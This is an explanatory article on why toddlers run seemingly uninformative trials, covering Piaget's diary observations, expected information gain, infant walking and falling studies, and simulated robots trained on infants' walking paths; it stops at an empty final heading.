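# Exploration in young children: why toddlers run many uninformative trials, and what this says about learning

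## What makes a trial informative or uninformative

Babies and toddlers pick things up, drop them, carry them about, walk off toward nothing in particular and repeat what they have just done. Psychologists want to know what children gain from this, but the answer isn't obvious. For example, at fifteen months Jacqueline Piaget let a stick fall outside the bars of her playpen, and it rolled a few centimetres across the floor. Her father handed it back. She lifted it a little and dropped it again to make it roll, about a dozen times. He then spread a cloth on the floor to stop the stick from rolling. Jacqueline dropped it, saw it lie still, reached between the bars and pushed it. After three or four rounds she gave up, without trying a drop from higher up.

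The father was the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who recorded this scene and many like it in *O Nascimento da Inteligência na Criança* (1986), the Portuguese edition of his French book about his three children's infancy.

A trial is one action together with its outcome, whether or not the child meant it as a test. Jacqueline's first drop showed her that a stick can roll. It is hard to identify a question that her tenth drop answered and the first nine had not. Toddlers run many trials like the tenth drop, and few seem chosen to answer a question. Yet toddlers learn fast. Perhaps most of these trials teach them nothing and they learn from the rest, or perhaps adult observers misjudge what the child is still unsure about.

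### Two pictures of the child

On one view, young children explore like scientists testing hypotheses. A child holds two or more explanations of something and picks an action whose outcome should differ between them. Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021) work from this view in *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*. They suggest that the intuitive theories young children build lay the foundation for scientific inquiry, and they ask whether a child can judge beforehand which observation would tell two explanations apart. If this view is right, a child should avoid actions whose outcome she can already predict, and she should stop when she has her answer. Jacqueline appeared to do neither with her stick.

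In the other picture, a child does something, changes it a little, and sees what happens. Piaget called this the "tertiary circular reaction". A circular reaction starts when a baby accidentally produces an interesting result and repeats the action to get it back. In the earlier, "secondary" form, the baby mostly wants the same result, as when a baby keeps pulling the strings that shake the toys over the cradle. In the tertiary form, the child varies the action while repeating it. *Infancy*, a chapter on Piaget's theory (Ginsburg and Opper, 2016), places this form at 12 to 18 months, though the clearest example comes from a ten-month-old.

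That baby was Laurent, Jacqueline's brother. At ten months and two days he found, while handling a soap case, that he could let go of it. At first he was interested in the letting go itself, and he did it again. Eight days later he was dropping bits of bread, which he had never eaten, and he ignored his hand and watched the bread fall. The next day, lying on his back, he dropped a toy swan, a box and other things with his arm held straight up or slanted, in front of his eyes or behind them. When something landed in a new place, such as his pillow, he dropped it there two or three more times before changing the position again. Once the swan, which he usually sucked, fell near his mouth, but he only began to open his mouth and repeated the drop three times.

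Piaget thought such trials start blind and become directed because each one guides the next. Jacqueline made this change within a few minutes while playing with a round box. At fourteen months, she was trying to pick up the box but could reach it with only one finger, and she pressed on its rim. The box tipped up and fell back. She put it down, pushed it as far away as she could, as if distance mattered, and pressed the middle, which only made it slide. She played at sliding it for a while. Then she moved her finger to the rim, the box tipped, and from then on she pressed only there. When Piaget offered her his cigarette case, she pressed it at different points, failed to tip it and lost interest.

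Piaget hedged on whether this was science. He called the behaviour an "experiment in order to see" and said it was still far from a scientific experiment, but he treated it as doing the same job for the child. In *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues went further, writing that Piaget's children looked very much as if they were testing hypotheses with data they had made themselves. Piaget's entry about the box fits that reading, but others fit it badly. When Jacqueline was thirteen months old, he let a round object fall onto her table from about 15 centimetres. She took it, set it down on the table, and was plainly disappointed that nothing more happened. She did this five or six times, but repetition alone did not lead her to drop it. After he had shown her again, she lifted the object to exactly the height he had used,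 then put it down on the table instead of letting go. At sixteen months, she was astonished when her stick happened to fall from high up and rolled right across the room. Given the stick back, she laid it gently on the floor and watched it for a good while, apparently waiting for it to roll by itself.

Piaget's observations cover three children, watched by their own parents, with no second observer to check the notes. Ginsburg and Opper list these faults but add that other investigators have generally replicated the observations. The notes are also limited as evidence about wasted trials, because Piaget recorded episodes that struck him and did not count how many times a child dropped something between them. His book therefore shows that toddlers can vary an action systematically, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

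### Exploring, exploiting, and two ways to explore

Whichever picture is right, the child gives something up to run her trials. Suppose she has a music box with several buttons and knows that the red one plays a song she likes. She exploits if she presses red because it is the best button she knows of, and she explores if she presses one she has never tried. Exploring gives her new information or experience, but she may miss out on a song. Gopnik's *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for psychologists that also proposes a theory of childhood, describes the trade-off as a search through a large box of possible actions. A search that stays near the starting point soon finds something good enough, but it can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would make them much better. A wide search avoids this problem but wastes time on options worse than the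 current one. Gopnik writes that no method gets the full benefit of both at once, though many good ones start wide and then narrow.

A child can explore randomly or in a directed way, and researchers who model reward games use a different formula for each. Suppose she has pressed a red button fifty times, a blue one twice and a green one never. If she explores randomly, her choices are noisy, so she sometimes presses something other than red, but her lack of experience with green doesn't make her more likely to choose it. If her exploration is directed, she chooses green because she knows least about it. To tell the two apart, researchers can let her press green until she is sure what it does, then see whether that certainty makes her less interested in it. It does if her exploration is directed, but if it is random, her interest depends only on how good green now seems to her.

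Pressing buttons at random doesn't test a hypothesis, and neither does preferring the unfamiliar green button. To prefer green, the child has to keep some track of which buttons she knows, but she doesn't need competing explanations of how the music box works. Random presses can still be informative, because a button pressed by accident gives the same outcome as one pressed on purpose, and a child who notices the outcome can learn as much from it. How much she can learn depends on what she did and what she believed beforehand, and it can be quantified.

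### Counting in bits

The measure is expected information gain: the average amount by which a trial should reduce uncertainty about which explanation is true. It rests on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and an outcome known for certain has 0. For an action $a$ and a set of explanations $h$, each believed with probability $p(h)$, the expected information gain is

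$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(\text{outcome}\mid a)-\sum_h p(h)\,H(\text{outcome}\mid a,h).$$

The first term is how unsure the child is about what will happen. The second is how unsure she would still be, on average, if she knew the true explanation. Subtracting the second from the first removes the uncertainty that comes from noise. If she already knows a coin is fair, each toss is as uncertain as a toss can be, but she learns nothing new about the coin from the result.

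A toy with two levers lights up when somebody presses both at once. This evidence is confounded because two possible causes occurred together, so either could explain the light. Suppose the child thinks that only one lever works the light and that left and right are equally likely, 0.5 each. If she presses both again, the toy will light up whichever lever is the cause. The outcome is certain, so both terms are zero and the trial yields 0 bits. If she presses the left lever alone, the toy lights up if left is the cause and stays dark if right is, so this one press identifies the cause. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, which makes the first term 1 bit. The second term is 0 because she could predict the outcome with certainty if she knew the cause. The gain is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

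A third possibility is that the toy is unreliable and works only half the time, whichever lever she presses. She now assigns a probability of 0.4 to the left lever, 0.4 to the right and 0.2 to the toy being unreliable. If she presses both levers, the chance of a light is 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The information gain is this entropy minus the uncertainty about the light that would remain if she knew the explanation. That uncertainty is 1 bit in the unreliable case, weighted by 0.2, or 0.2 bits, so the gain is about 0.27 bits. If she presses one lever alone, the chance of a light is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and the gain is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits.

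Starting from the child's beliefs, as Ruggeri and colleagues do, gives the same figure. Before she presses both levers, her uncertainty about the three explanations is 1.52 bits. If the toy stays dark (probability 0.1), she knows it is unreliable and her uncertainty drops to zero. If it lights up, she still has 1.39 bits. Her average uncertainty after the trial is therefore 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.25 bits, which is 0.27 bits less than before. This average reduction is called mutual information in the theory of experimental design, and *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* uses it to score how informative an experiment can be about rival hypotheses.

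So pressing both levers again gives the second child some information, though it gives the first none. If the toy keeps lighting up, a second repeat of the double press yields about 0.20 bits and a third about 0.13, as she becomes less suspicious that the toy is unreliable. Pressing a single lever is still more informative for her. But pressing both becomes the most informative choice if she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the toy has stopped working since the last press, and a 0.25 probability for each lever that it is the one that works the toy.

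| What the child thinks possible | Press both again | Press one lever alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever 0.5, right lever 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Left 0.4, right 0.4, unreliable toy 0.2 | 0.27 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Left 0.25, right 0.25, toy has stopped working 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Left lever for certain | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An uninformative trial is one whose outcome would be the same under every explanation *the learner is considering*. An adult who has the first row in mind will consider the double press wasted, but it is the best available move for a child who has the third row in mind. A child who is sure of her answer, as in the last row, can expect to learn nothing from any press, even if she is wrong.

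### Whose list of explanations?

Jiang and Lucas (2024) describe a similar hypothetical case in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*. A child has two batteries and a small lamp that lights if at least one good battery is in the circuit. Either battery may be good or dead, so there are four possibilities. If all four are equally likely, testing one battery rules out half of them and gives 1 bit of information, while testing both together gives 0.81 bits. But if the child thinks both are probably dead, with a probability of 0.7 for "both dead" and 0.1 for each of the others, she should test them together, because the joint test gives 0.88 bits and the single test 0.72. If instead she is nearly sure that at least one battery works, the joint test gives very little information, since she already expects the lamp to light.

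Jiang and Lucas add a case in which the lamp needs two good batteries. A single battery never lights it, so a child who tests them one at a time learns nothing about any of them, though a careful scientist would test them that way if one good battery were enough. The child's list of possibilities therefore has to cover how batteries and lamps work as well as which battery is good. An adult who already knows how they work may not realize that the child has to work this out too.

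By the age of four or five, many children respond to the fact that how informative a trial is depends on the alternatives. Siegel and colleagues showed 16 children (average age four years seven months) two closed boxes. They said that one held either a shiny pencil or a plain pencil, and that the other held either a shiny pencil or a small pillow. Both held a shiny pencil, and both made the same sound when the experimenter shook them. When asked which box they wanted to open to find the shiny pencil, 81 per cent of the children chose the one that might have held a pillow. The sound ruled out a pillow but was little help in telling a shiny pencil from a plain one. Siegel and colleagues leave open whether toddlers could do anything similar.

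Any repetition can seem informative if we are free to guess what the child was testing. We could suppose, for example, that Jacqueline was checking whether sticks change with repeated use. A claim that a toddler's tenth drop was a good experiment therefore needs evidence, apart from the drop itself, of what she had in mind.

Ruggeri and colleagues played a version of twenty questions with 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. Sixteen pictures formed nested groups (owls within birds within animals, for example), and the player had to find out which group shared a hidden property. There were 14 possible answers, all equally likely at the start, so the researchers could calculate how much information each question would provide. A good opening question, about all the animals, provided 1.29 bits, while one about the owls provided 0.75. Once only one answer was left, any further question provided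 zero. Yet 83 per cent of the 7-year-olds asked at least one such question, as did 70 per cent of the 10-year-olds and 52 per cent of the adults. The researchers report that some children, while picking extra objects in a second version of the game, said they thought they had the answer and wanted one more question to make certain.

Even here, the zero depends on the researchers' list of 14 possible solutions. They point out that a child might have considered combinations missing from the list, such as "desks or high chairs". No child offered one as a solution, which is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out. This game also has explicit rules and players who can talk, whereas nobody has a comparable list of what a one-year-old with a stick might be testing.

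### No goal, no hypothesis, no information

Having no goal, having no hypothesis and learning nothing are different things, though people who watch toddlers easily confuse them. The cases above show the differences. The 7-year-old who asks one question too many has a goal and a hypothesis, but by the researchers' measure her extra question provides no information. When Jacqueline's finger first tipped the round box, her goal was to pick it up. She had no hypothesis about tipping, but she learned something new from the trial. Laurent had no evident use for the bread he dropped, but he watched it fall with great interest.

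Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. A film can show whether a child was heading for something and whether she stopped when she got it, which is evidence about her goals. Testing whether she held a hypothesis takes more than film. Researchers have to start some children with clear evidence and others with confounded evidence, and see whether their choices differ. Calling a trial uninformative also requires a list of the explanations being compared.

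Trials without a hypothesis raise a harder problem, because expected information gain can't be calculated without a set of explanations and their probabilities. For Laurent's swan, it is undefined rather than zero until somebody supplies them. If an adult supplies them, the result measures how informative the trial would be for the adult. The formula also scores a trial only by how well it distinguishes between explanations already on the list, so an accident that suggests a new explanation, as the tipping box may have done, gets no credit for that. If much of what toddlers do helps them discover what questions to ask, expected information gain will undervalue it.

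Judging a trial only by what it reveals about an object also leaves out the physical practice it gives. Each time Jacqueline dropped a stick and fetched it, she bent, reached and got up again, even if she learned nothing new about sticks. She played this game for months, and Piaget noted that by seventeen months she could pick up what she had thrown without sitting down, and stand up again without holding on to anything. She might have managed that anyway at her age, and one child's diary isn't enough to show how much the game contributed.

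## What infants and toddlers do when nobody sets them a task

Piaget wrote down the episodes that struck him, so we can't learn from his notes how much of a toddler's day such episodes fill. Researchers now film toddlers at play and count what the children do, frame by frame. Much of this work comes from Karen Adolph's Action Lab at New York University. A lot of it is about walking, because researchers can see on film when a child starts and stops, but can only guess at her thoughts.

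### Steps by the hour

For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph and her colleagues filmed infants playing freely in a laboratory playroom. According to *The Psychologist*, the sample was 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months, some of whom still crawled. Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. They covered about 700 metres an hour, although they were moving for only a third of the time.

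Comparing the crawlers with the walkers helps explain why babies who are good at crawling after months of practice give it up for clumsy first steps. New walkers got further than expert crawlers in the same time and fell about as often. With more walking experience, infants took more steps and fell less.

Infants vary widely around these averages. Some take dozens of steps an hour and others take several thousand, according to *Variations in Infants’ Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion* (Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues, 2024).

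### Where the walking goes

The traditional explanation for all this walking is that infants see something and go to get it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes "an explosion of new goals" in babies who have just learned to crawl. This view has some support. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 50 infants seen at 11 and 13 months, in which walkers were more likely than crawlers to get to distant objects, carry things and approach their mothers to share them.

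Infants do not walk mainly to reach things. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, estimate that about 40 per cent of walking bouts are directed at a destination. In most of the others, the infant steps on the spot or stops in the middle of the room, with no evident destination within arm's reach. Between 30 and 50 per cent of bouts have only one to three steps. Infants also often take indirect routes, with 73 per cent of paths curving and 82 per cent of bouts including backward or sideways steps.

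Short bouts and winding paths are as common in experienced walkers as in new ones, which suggests that clumsiness does not explain them. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* also found, using videos of infants at home, that more experienced walkers fell less often but did not stop less often. It counted only pauses of more than four seconds as stops, so it may have missed a difference in shorter ones.

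Cole, Robinson and Adolph (2016), in *Bouts of steps*, looked for signs of a plan in how long the bouts lasted. Suppose a girl is walking to a ball ten steps away. She is unlikely to stop after four steps and very likely to stop after ten, so her chance of stopping depends on how far she has come. The researchers estimated this chance for infants who had already taken a given number of steps. It hardly changed: infants were as likely to stop after five steps as after fifty. If the chance of stopping after any step is always $q$, then

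$$P(\text{bout lasts more than } n \text{ steps})=(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.2$, for example, 49 per cent of bouts end within three steps, close to the top of the observed range. In this model, a child who has taken five steps can expect to take as many more steps as a child who has taken one. Cole and colleagues concluded that infant walking is a random process that serves exploration.

"Random" here means that how long a bout has lasted doesn't help predict when it will end, though the child may still have a reason for stopping. Purposeful walking can also produce a flat stopping rate. If toys lie at many different distances, a child who always walks to a toy may make many short trips and a few long ones, and her pooled bouts could look much like those of a child who stops at random. Where bouts end is therefore better evidence of whether a child was walking to something than how long they last.

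Whether a bout of walking ends at a destination depends on how its end is defined. In their 2024 experiment, Hoch and colleagues counted a bout as over once both of the infant's feet had been on the floor for half a second. Under this rule, if a boy crossing the room to his mother pauses for a second to look at a ball, his trip counts as two bouts, and the first ends in the middle of the floor. Some of the bouts recorded as ending there may be parts of longer trips.

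Eye movements are better evidence of what infants intend. In *Where Infants Go*, Hoch, Rachwani and Adolph (2019) fitted 12-month-olds with head-mounted eye trackers. Both crawlers and walkers mostly took steps on the spot while looking at something they could already reach. When they did go to a destination, they took a short, straight path to something they had looked at before setting off. The traditional explanation therefore fits some bouts but not most. Crawlers went to destinations more often than walkers of the same age, the opposite of what we'd expect if babies started walking mainly to fetch things.

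A child without a visible destination can still have an aim. She may want to see the room from another angle, get away from her mother or feel what turning around is like. She may also set off for a toy and forget about it after three steps. All these cases look much the same on film.

### The empty room

Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph got around part of this difficulty in *It's the journey, not the destination* (2019) by removing the destinations. They put some 15-month-olds in a room with a stroller, a ball and other toys designed to get children moving, and others in a room without any toys. Caregivers were present but did not interact with the infants. In the room with toys, most bouts of walking involved a toy. But to the researchers' surprise, infants in the room without toys walked just as much.

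Infants will walk without a toy to walk to or push. *Increasing the cost of movement*, a 2019 conference poster, goes further and claims that infants need no destination at all. This is a little too strong, because infants could still walk to their caregiver in the otherwise empty room.

It would also be wrong to conclude that toys make no difference. In their 2024 experiment, Hoch and colleagues watched 40 infants aged 12 to 22 months, each in four conditions of about eight minutes. The playroom was four metres by eight. It held either toys for the whole body (a grocery cart, a big ball, a broom, a stroller and a bucket of small balls) or toys mostly for the hands (a xylophone, a pop-up toy, bricks, a plush pig and a shape sorter). The caregiver either played with the infant or sat at the side filling in questionnaires. The infants spent these shares of the time in motion:

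| Toys in the room | Infant playing alone | Infant playing with caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole body | 47% | 45% |
| For the hands | 31% | 14% |

This experiment did not include an empty room. But if toddlers walk as much in an empty room as in one with strollers and balls, and much less in one with xylophones and bricks, then perhaps they walk by default until something keeps them in one place. They stay there longer when a caregiver joins in with the bricks.

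The infants did not always use the toys as the researchers had expected. They carried the pig around the room, and stood or sat by the bucket taking balls out and putting them back. The newest walkers, when alone, moved about as much with one set of toys as with the other. Infants with more walking experience moved more when they had things to push and roll, but not when they had xylophones and bricks. Toddlers seem to learn to use what a room offers for walking, which suggests their walking is more than restlessness.

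*Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* disputes the claim that infants move without goals. The study followed the same infants and their mothers through free-play sessions, from when the infants could sit until they walked. It recorded the infants' postures, what they did with objects and how often they moved from one target to another. As the infants became more mobile, they travelled further, did more with the objects in the room and moved to new targets more often.

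These results are compatible with the New York ones. Suppose a child makes 50 bouts of walking in an hour and reaches something in 40 per cent of them, or 20 bouts. A few months later she makes 150 bouts in an hour and still reaches something in 40 per cent. She now reaches 60 targets, three times as many, so a researcher who counts targets will see movement becoming more purposeful, even though 60 per cent of her bouts still end nowhere. Both measures are right, but the share of bouts that end nowhere is the better guide to how much of the walking needs some other explanation.

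### Ten seconds with a spoon

Infants handle objects in many short bouts. For *Infant exuberant object play at home* (2022), Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues filmed 40 infants aged 13 to 23 months in their homes and coded 10,015 bouts of handling an object, about 250 per infant. The median bout lasted 9.8 seconds, and together the bouts took up about 60 per cent of the infants' time. The infants played with household objects as often as with toys.

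Many good experiments take less than ten seconds. A child with the two-lever toy from the last section could press the left lever, see the light and have her answer in two seconds. The length of a bout is therefore weak evidence of whether it was informative. We'd also need to know what the child did with the object and whether she had done it before. A child who goes back to a spoon for the fifth time may be repeating herself, or she may be banging it on a pan for the first time.

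The counts show that infants don't finish with one object before they start on the next. In Gopnik's terms, this looks more like a wide search than a narrow one, although infants who kept dropping objects because something else distracted them would produce the same counts.

### What a fall changes

Researchers in Adolph's laboratory found that falls during free play did little to change what infants did next. They examined video of 563 falls by 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months. The infants fussed after only 4 per cent of the falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8 per cent. The infants were playing again within seconds. They walked as much after a fall as before it, and they didn't avoid the objects or raised surfaces involved.

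One reason is that the falls were mild. Infants are small, and they usually caught themselves before their head or trunk hit the floor. Parents reported that only 2 per cent of the infants had ever needed medical attention for a fall. The researchers suggest that a learner who discounts early mistakes will keep practising long enough to master a skill. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

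But an infant can learn from a fall without changing how much she walks afterwards or what she avoids, which is what the researchers measured. She might put her foot down a little differently next time, and neither measure would show it. Falls become rarer with experience, so infants are learning something about how to stay upright, whether from the falls or from the thousands of steps in between.

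Infants are also much more careful when they have reason to be. Adolph and colleagues report that infants who come to a narrow bridge first glance at it from a distance. If it looks risky, they slow down, shorten their steps and feel it with their feet. If it then seems impossible to walk across, they try other routes or other ways of moving. They start with the easiest way of getting information and use the ones that take more effort only when they need to. This fits the picture of the child as a scientist much better than anything they do on a playroom floor. Toddlers can therefore gather information in an orderly way, but a toddler wandering about on a flat carpet has much less to lose by just taking a step.

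### The rest of the day

Most of these studies cover an hour or less of play, but a toddler's day also includes meals, naps and travel. Franchak, Ford and colleagues, in *Infants’ Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration* (2026), texted the caregivers of 120 infants across the United States at ten random moments a day and asked what the infant was doing right then. They collected 11,531 reports on infants aged 4 to 7 months and 10 to 13 months. Play took up 48 per cent of waking time, eating and drinking 22 per cent, and errands 12 per cent. The caregivers counted general "hanging out" as play, so the category is broad.

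What infants could do depended heavily on the activity. On errands, they were in a seat, a stroller or an adult's arms 97 per cent of the time. During play, this fell to 17 per cent for the older infants, who were upright for 43 per cent of their playtime and held an object for 45 per cent of it. At meals, they held an object 51 per cent of the time. Both object-holding figures are lower than the 60 per cent that Herzberg and colleagues found, but these infants were younger, and their caregivers reported whether they were holding something at one moment, while Herzberg and colleagues coded every contact from video.

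The hourly step counts therefore don't apply to the whole day. If a toddler is awake for 11 hours, plays for half of them and walks at the playroom rate while playing, she takes about 13,000 steps and falls about 94 times. These figures are rough, because nobody has precisely counted a full day of steps.

Recordings of whole days also show that infants change position often. Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants’ Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking*, had 67 infants in Southern California wear leggings with motion sensors at the hips and ankles. A computer model used the signals to classify the infant's position every two seconds as lying on the back or front, sitting, upright or held in someone's arms. It agreed with human observers 89 per cent of the time. The 781 hours of recordings contained 62,201 separate periods in a single position,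 and 86 per cent of them lasted less than a minute.

But these short bouts added up to only 28 per cent of waking time. Fewer than one bout in a hundred lasted more than 25 minutes, yet these long bouts took up 12 per cent of the time. Thirteen lasted more than an hour, so an hour-long film could not have captured any of them in full. Short bouts made up 87 per cent of all bouts at 11 to 14 months, against 79 per cent at 4 to 7 months. Within the older group, though, walkers had fewer short bouts than infants who couldn't walk yet, perhaps because a walker can look around, carry a toy and move without sitting down in between.

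Infants spent many of the longest bouts sitting, and the researchers suspect that high chairs explain some of them. Adults decide much of what infants get to try. *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?* (2025) notes that babies who can't yet sit often depend on a caregiver to put objects within reach, while babies who crawl or walk can choose objects for themselves.

### Does the practice matter?

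According to Adolph and colleagues, infants walk for whatever reasons they have at that moment, and the practice that helps them learn to walk is a by-product. Infants don't set out to build up experience, any more than they set out to build a vocabulary.

There is good evidence that practice in general helps. The number of days since a child began walking predicts her skill better than her age or body measurements do. But age and experience are hard to separate; their correlation was 0.83 among the 40 infants in the 2024 playroom experiment. Firmer evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some babies to a few minutes a day of stepping practice or gentle posture training. Those babies walked earlier than the others.

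Caregivers in some African and Caribbean communities help their babies practice stepping, and the babies walk earlier than Western norms. In parts of central Asia, caregivers bind infants from neck to toe in a cradle, and the Ache of Paraguay carry theirs for nearly all of their waking time. These infants reach motor milestones later than the norms.

All of this evidence concerns practice that adults provided or prevented. It doesn't show that short, winding, apparently aimless bouts of walking teach infants more than the same number of steps toward a toy would. Simulated robots trained on infant-like paths did better in new settings than robots trained on uniform paths, but Adolph and colleagues still list the relative contributions of the amount and variety of walking as an open question.

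We also don't know how common such wandering is worldwide. Infants kept in a cradle or carried on their mother's back have far fewer chances to do it. The playroom studies mostly recruited families around New York, and Adolph and colleagues say that research on young, middle-class Western adults and their children leaves out 95 per cent of the world's population. The text-message study's sample was closer to the American population in ethnicity, and about a quarter of its families lived in towns, villages or rural areas. But the study required a caregiver to be with the infant all day, so families who used full-time daycare were unlikely to take part.

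## Robots trained on infants' walking paths

Ori Ossmy, Karen Adolph and their colleagues tested whether winding walks teach babies more than straight ones by sending simulated robots along paths that infants had taken. Testing this directly would mean making some babies walk only in straight lines for a few months while others wandered, which parents wouldn't agree to. Ten minutes of straight walking a day would change very little, because infants at play take about 2,400 steps an hour anyway. With simulated robots, the researchers could start each one from the same state and decide exactly what it practised.

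### Infants' paths against lines, circles and squares

For *Variety Wins* (2018), Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues filmed 90 infants between 10 and 20 months old for 20 minutes each in a large playroom. They marked where each footstep landed. To build a training course, they picked 15 infants at random, took four minutes of walking from each, cut long pauses to two seconds and joined the pieces into an hour-long route. They laid this route out on a simulated soccer field, where the robot had to walk to each point in turn and stop wherever the infant had stopped.

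The robot was modelled on the Nao, a humanoid 57 centimetres tall. It came with a walking program that had more than 40 adjustable settings, such as how high to lift the foot and how long a step should last. With the original settings, it walked slowly but steadily. Training adjusted 25 of these settings.

The training method came from MacAlpine, Barrett and colleagues (2012), in *Design and Optimization of an Omnidirectional Humanoid Walk*, who had built it for robot soccer competitions. A search program tries a batch of slightly different settings, scores each one on the course, and draws the next batch from around the best. For each target on the course, the score is

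$$\text{score}=d\times\frac{t_{\text{allowed}}}{t_{\text{taken}}}-F,$$

where $d$ is the distance covered toward the target and $F$ is 5 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the target is 2 metres away and the robot has 6 seconds. If it arrives in 4 seconds, it scores 2 × 6/4 = 3. If it falls, gets up and arrives just in time, it scores 2 − 5 = −3. Where it is supposed to stand still, it loses points for moving.

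Ossmy and colleagues trained three other teams, one each on a straight line, a circle and a square, and left a fifth team with the original settings. Each team then played 1,000 ten-minute, eleven-a-side matches against each of the others. All the teams used the same programs for kicking and other skills, so they differed only in how they walked.

| Training | Won | Tied | Lost | Infant-path team's average lead over this team |
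|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 | |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 | 0.25 goals |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 | 0.77 goals |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 | 2.74 goals |
| None | 0 | 400 | 3,600 | 5.85 goals |

The infant-path team hardly ever lost, but its lead over the square team was only a quarter of a goal per match.

For a second tournament, the researchers sorted the other 75 infants into five groups of 15, based on how much their paths varied in shape, step direction and number of steps, and on how often they started and stopped. Each group's paths made one training course. The team whose course was relatively high on all four measures won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. A team that had practised only straight lines never scored a goal.

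### Was it the variety?

The training courses in the first tournament differed in length as well as variety. The infants' course lasted an hour, the straight-line course 90 seconds, and the circle and square courses less than three minutes each. All the trained teams went through 300 rounds of the search. In earlier work, scores on geometric paths had stopped improving after 200 rounds, so extra rounds probably wouldn't have helped the straight-line team. But the search tested each setting for the infant-path team on a course 40 times as long as the straight-line one, so a bad setting was less likely to get a good score by luck. The second tournament is better evidence for the effect of variety because all five infant courses lasted an hour.

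Ossmy and colleagues report only one final set of walking settings for each course. A thousand matches are enough to show that one set beats another, but not that a second search on the same course, or on a course from 15 other infants with equally varied paths, would give the same result. Five courses are also too few to show which kind of variety matters. The team that came last had practised on paths with very varied step directions and many stops, but little variety in shape.

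MacAlpine and colleagues had already found, without using infants' paths, that training robots on a narrow task can leave them unstable in other movements. When they trained a robot only to walk straight ahead, its speed rose from 0.64 to 0.78 metres a second, but it usually fell when it switched between this walk and its general-purpose one. A team of robots trained to dribble a ball toward the goal was unsteady whenever it had to stop. It lost by about two goals a match to a team that had practised on a course with curves, spirals, sudden stops and quick changes of direction.

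Engineers designed that course by hand, with soccer in mind. Nobody has reported a match between a team trained on such a course and one trained on infants' paths. Ossmy and colleagues say only that their most varied infant paths could "possibly" produce a team able to beat the 2017 champions, who had also trained on a varied, hand-picked course. So there is good evidence that varied practice prepares robots for soccer better than uniform practice, but no evidence that the variety in infants' paths is better than the variety an engineer would design.

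The robot experiment also provides little evidence about walking without a goal. An infant may have wandered into the middle of the room for no reason, but the robot that followed her path always had a target and earned points for reaching it. The experiment therefore tests winding routes, which a child could also produce by walking around the furniture to collect toys. The robot did not choose where to go, either. The search program explored different walking settings and scored them on the infants' paths.

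### Falling without a penalty

Infants fall often and usually carry on playing as if nothing had happened. In *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of robot to test whether treating falls so lightly helps a learner. They again built five hour-long courses from the paths of 75 infants. They trained the robot with the penalty $F$ set at 0, 2.5, 5 (the standard value), 10 or 500, then tested it for an hour on the course it had practised or on one of the other four. They ran each combination of penalty, training course and test course 100 times, for a total of 5 × 5 × 5 × 100 = 12,500 simulations.

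On both practised and new courses, the robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest, and those trained with a penalty of 500 walked the shortest distance. The researchers also measured how much training had improved each robot's score, deducting the standard 5 points for every fall in the test, whatever the penalty had been in training. The robots trained with no penalty also improved most, even though falls lowered their scores.

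A likely reason is that a heavy penalty makes the search too cautious. With $F$ at 500, a single fall cancels more than 150 successes worth 3 points each, so the search rejects any setting that leads to a fall, however fast the robot walks the rest of the time. Without a penalty, it can keep a fast, wobbly walk and improve it. This caution may do more harm on unfamiliar routes. The researchers compared the penalties in pairs, and in eight of the ten comparisons the lower penalty gave a larger advantage on new courses than on practised ones, for both distance and score.

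Even without a separate penalty, falling still lowered a robot's score because it took time. In the earlier example, a robot that falls and arrives after 6 seconds scores 2 instead of 3. The simulations therefore suggest only that a learner needs no punishment beyond a mistake's own consequences, not that mistakes shouldn't matter.

The effect was also small. The published statistics imply that the penalty accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation between runs in distance on practised courses, and 0.7 per cent of the variation in score improvement. Most of the rest was chance differences between runs. With so many simulations, even an effect this small is easy to detect.

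The simulations couldn't test whether mild falls also help infants by keeping them willing to practise, because the robot practised on the same course regardless of the penalty for falling. If mild falls do help in this way, a high penalty would hinder infants more than it hindered the robot.

Infants do learn from falls when the place itself causes them. Ossmy and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly fell into a clearly marked foam pit. Over time, the infants touched the foam more before crossing, waited longer, and avoided it or found another way across. But most everyday falls have nothing to do with the place. An infant's legs give way, she loses her balance while turning her head, or she trips over her own feet. If she learned from such falls to avoid the spot, or to stop turning her head, she would be worse off.

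*Learning while developing*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, claims much more than these results show. It describes infants' variable, error-filled practice as "optimally suited" to building intelligent behaviour, and cites robot models as support. The robot studies compared a handful of courses and five penalties, using a robot that could already walk, couldn't get hurt and didn't grow. They support varied practice with small penalties for mistakes, but they can't show that infants' practice is optimal.

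### Does variable movement help people learn?

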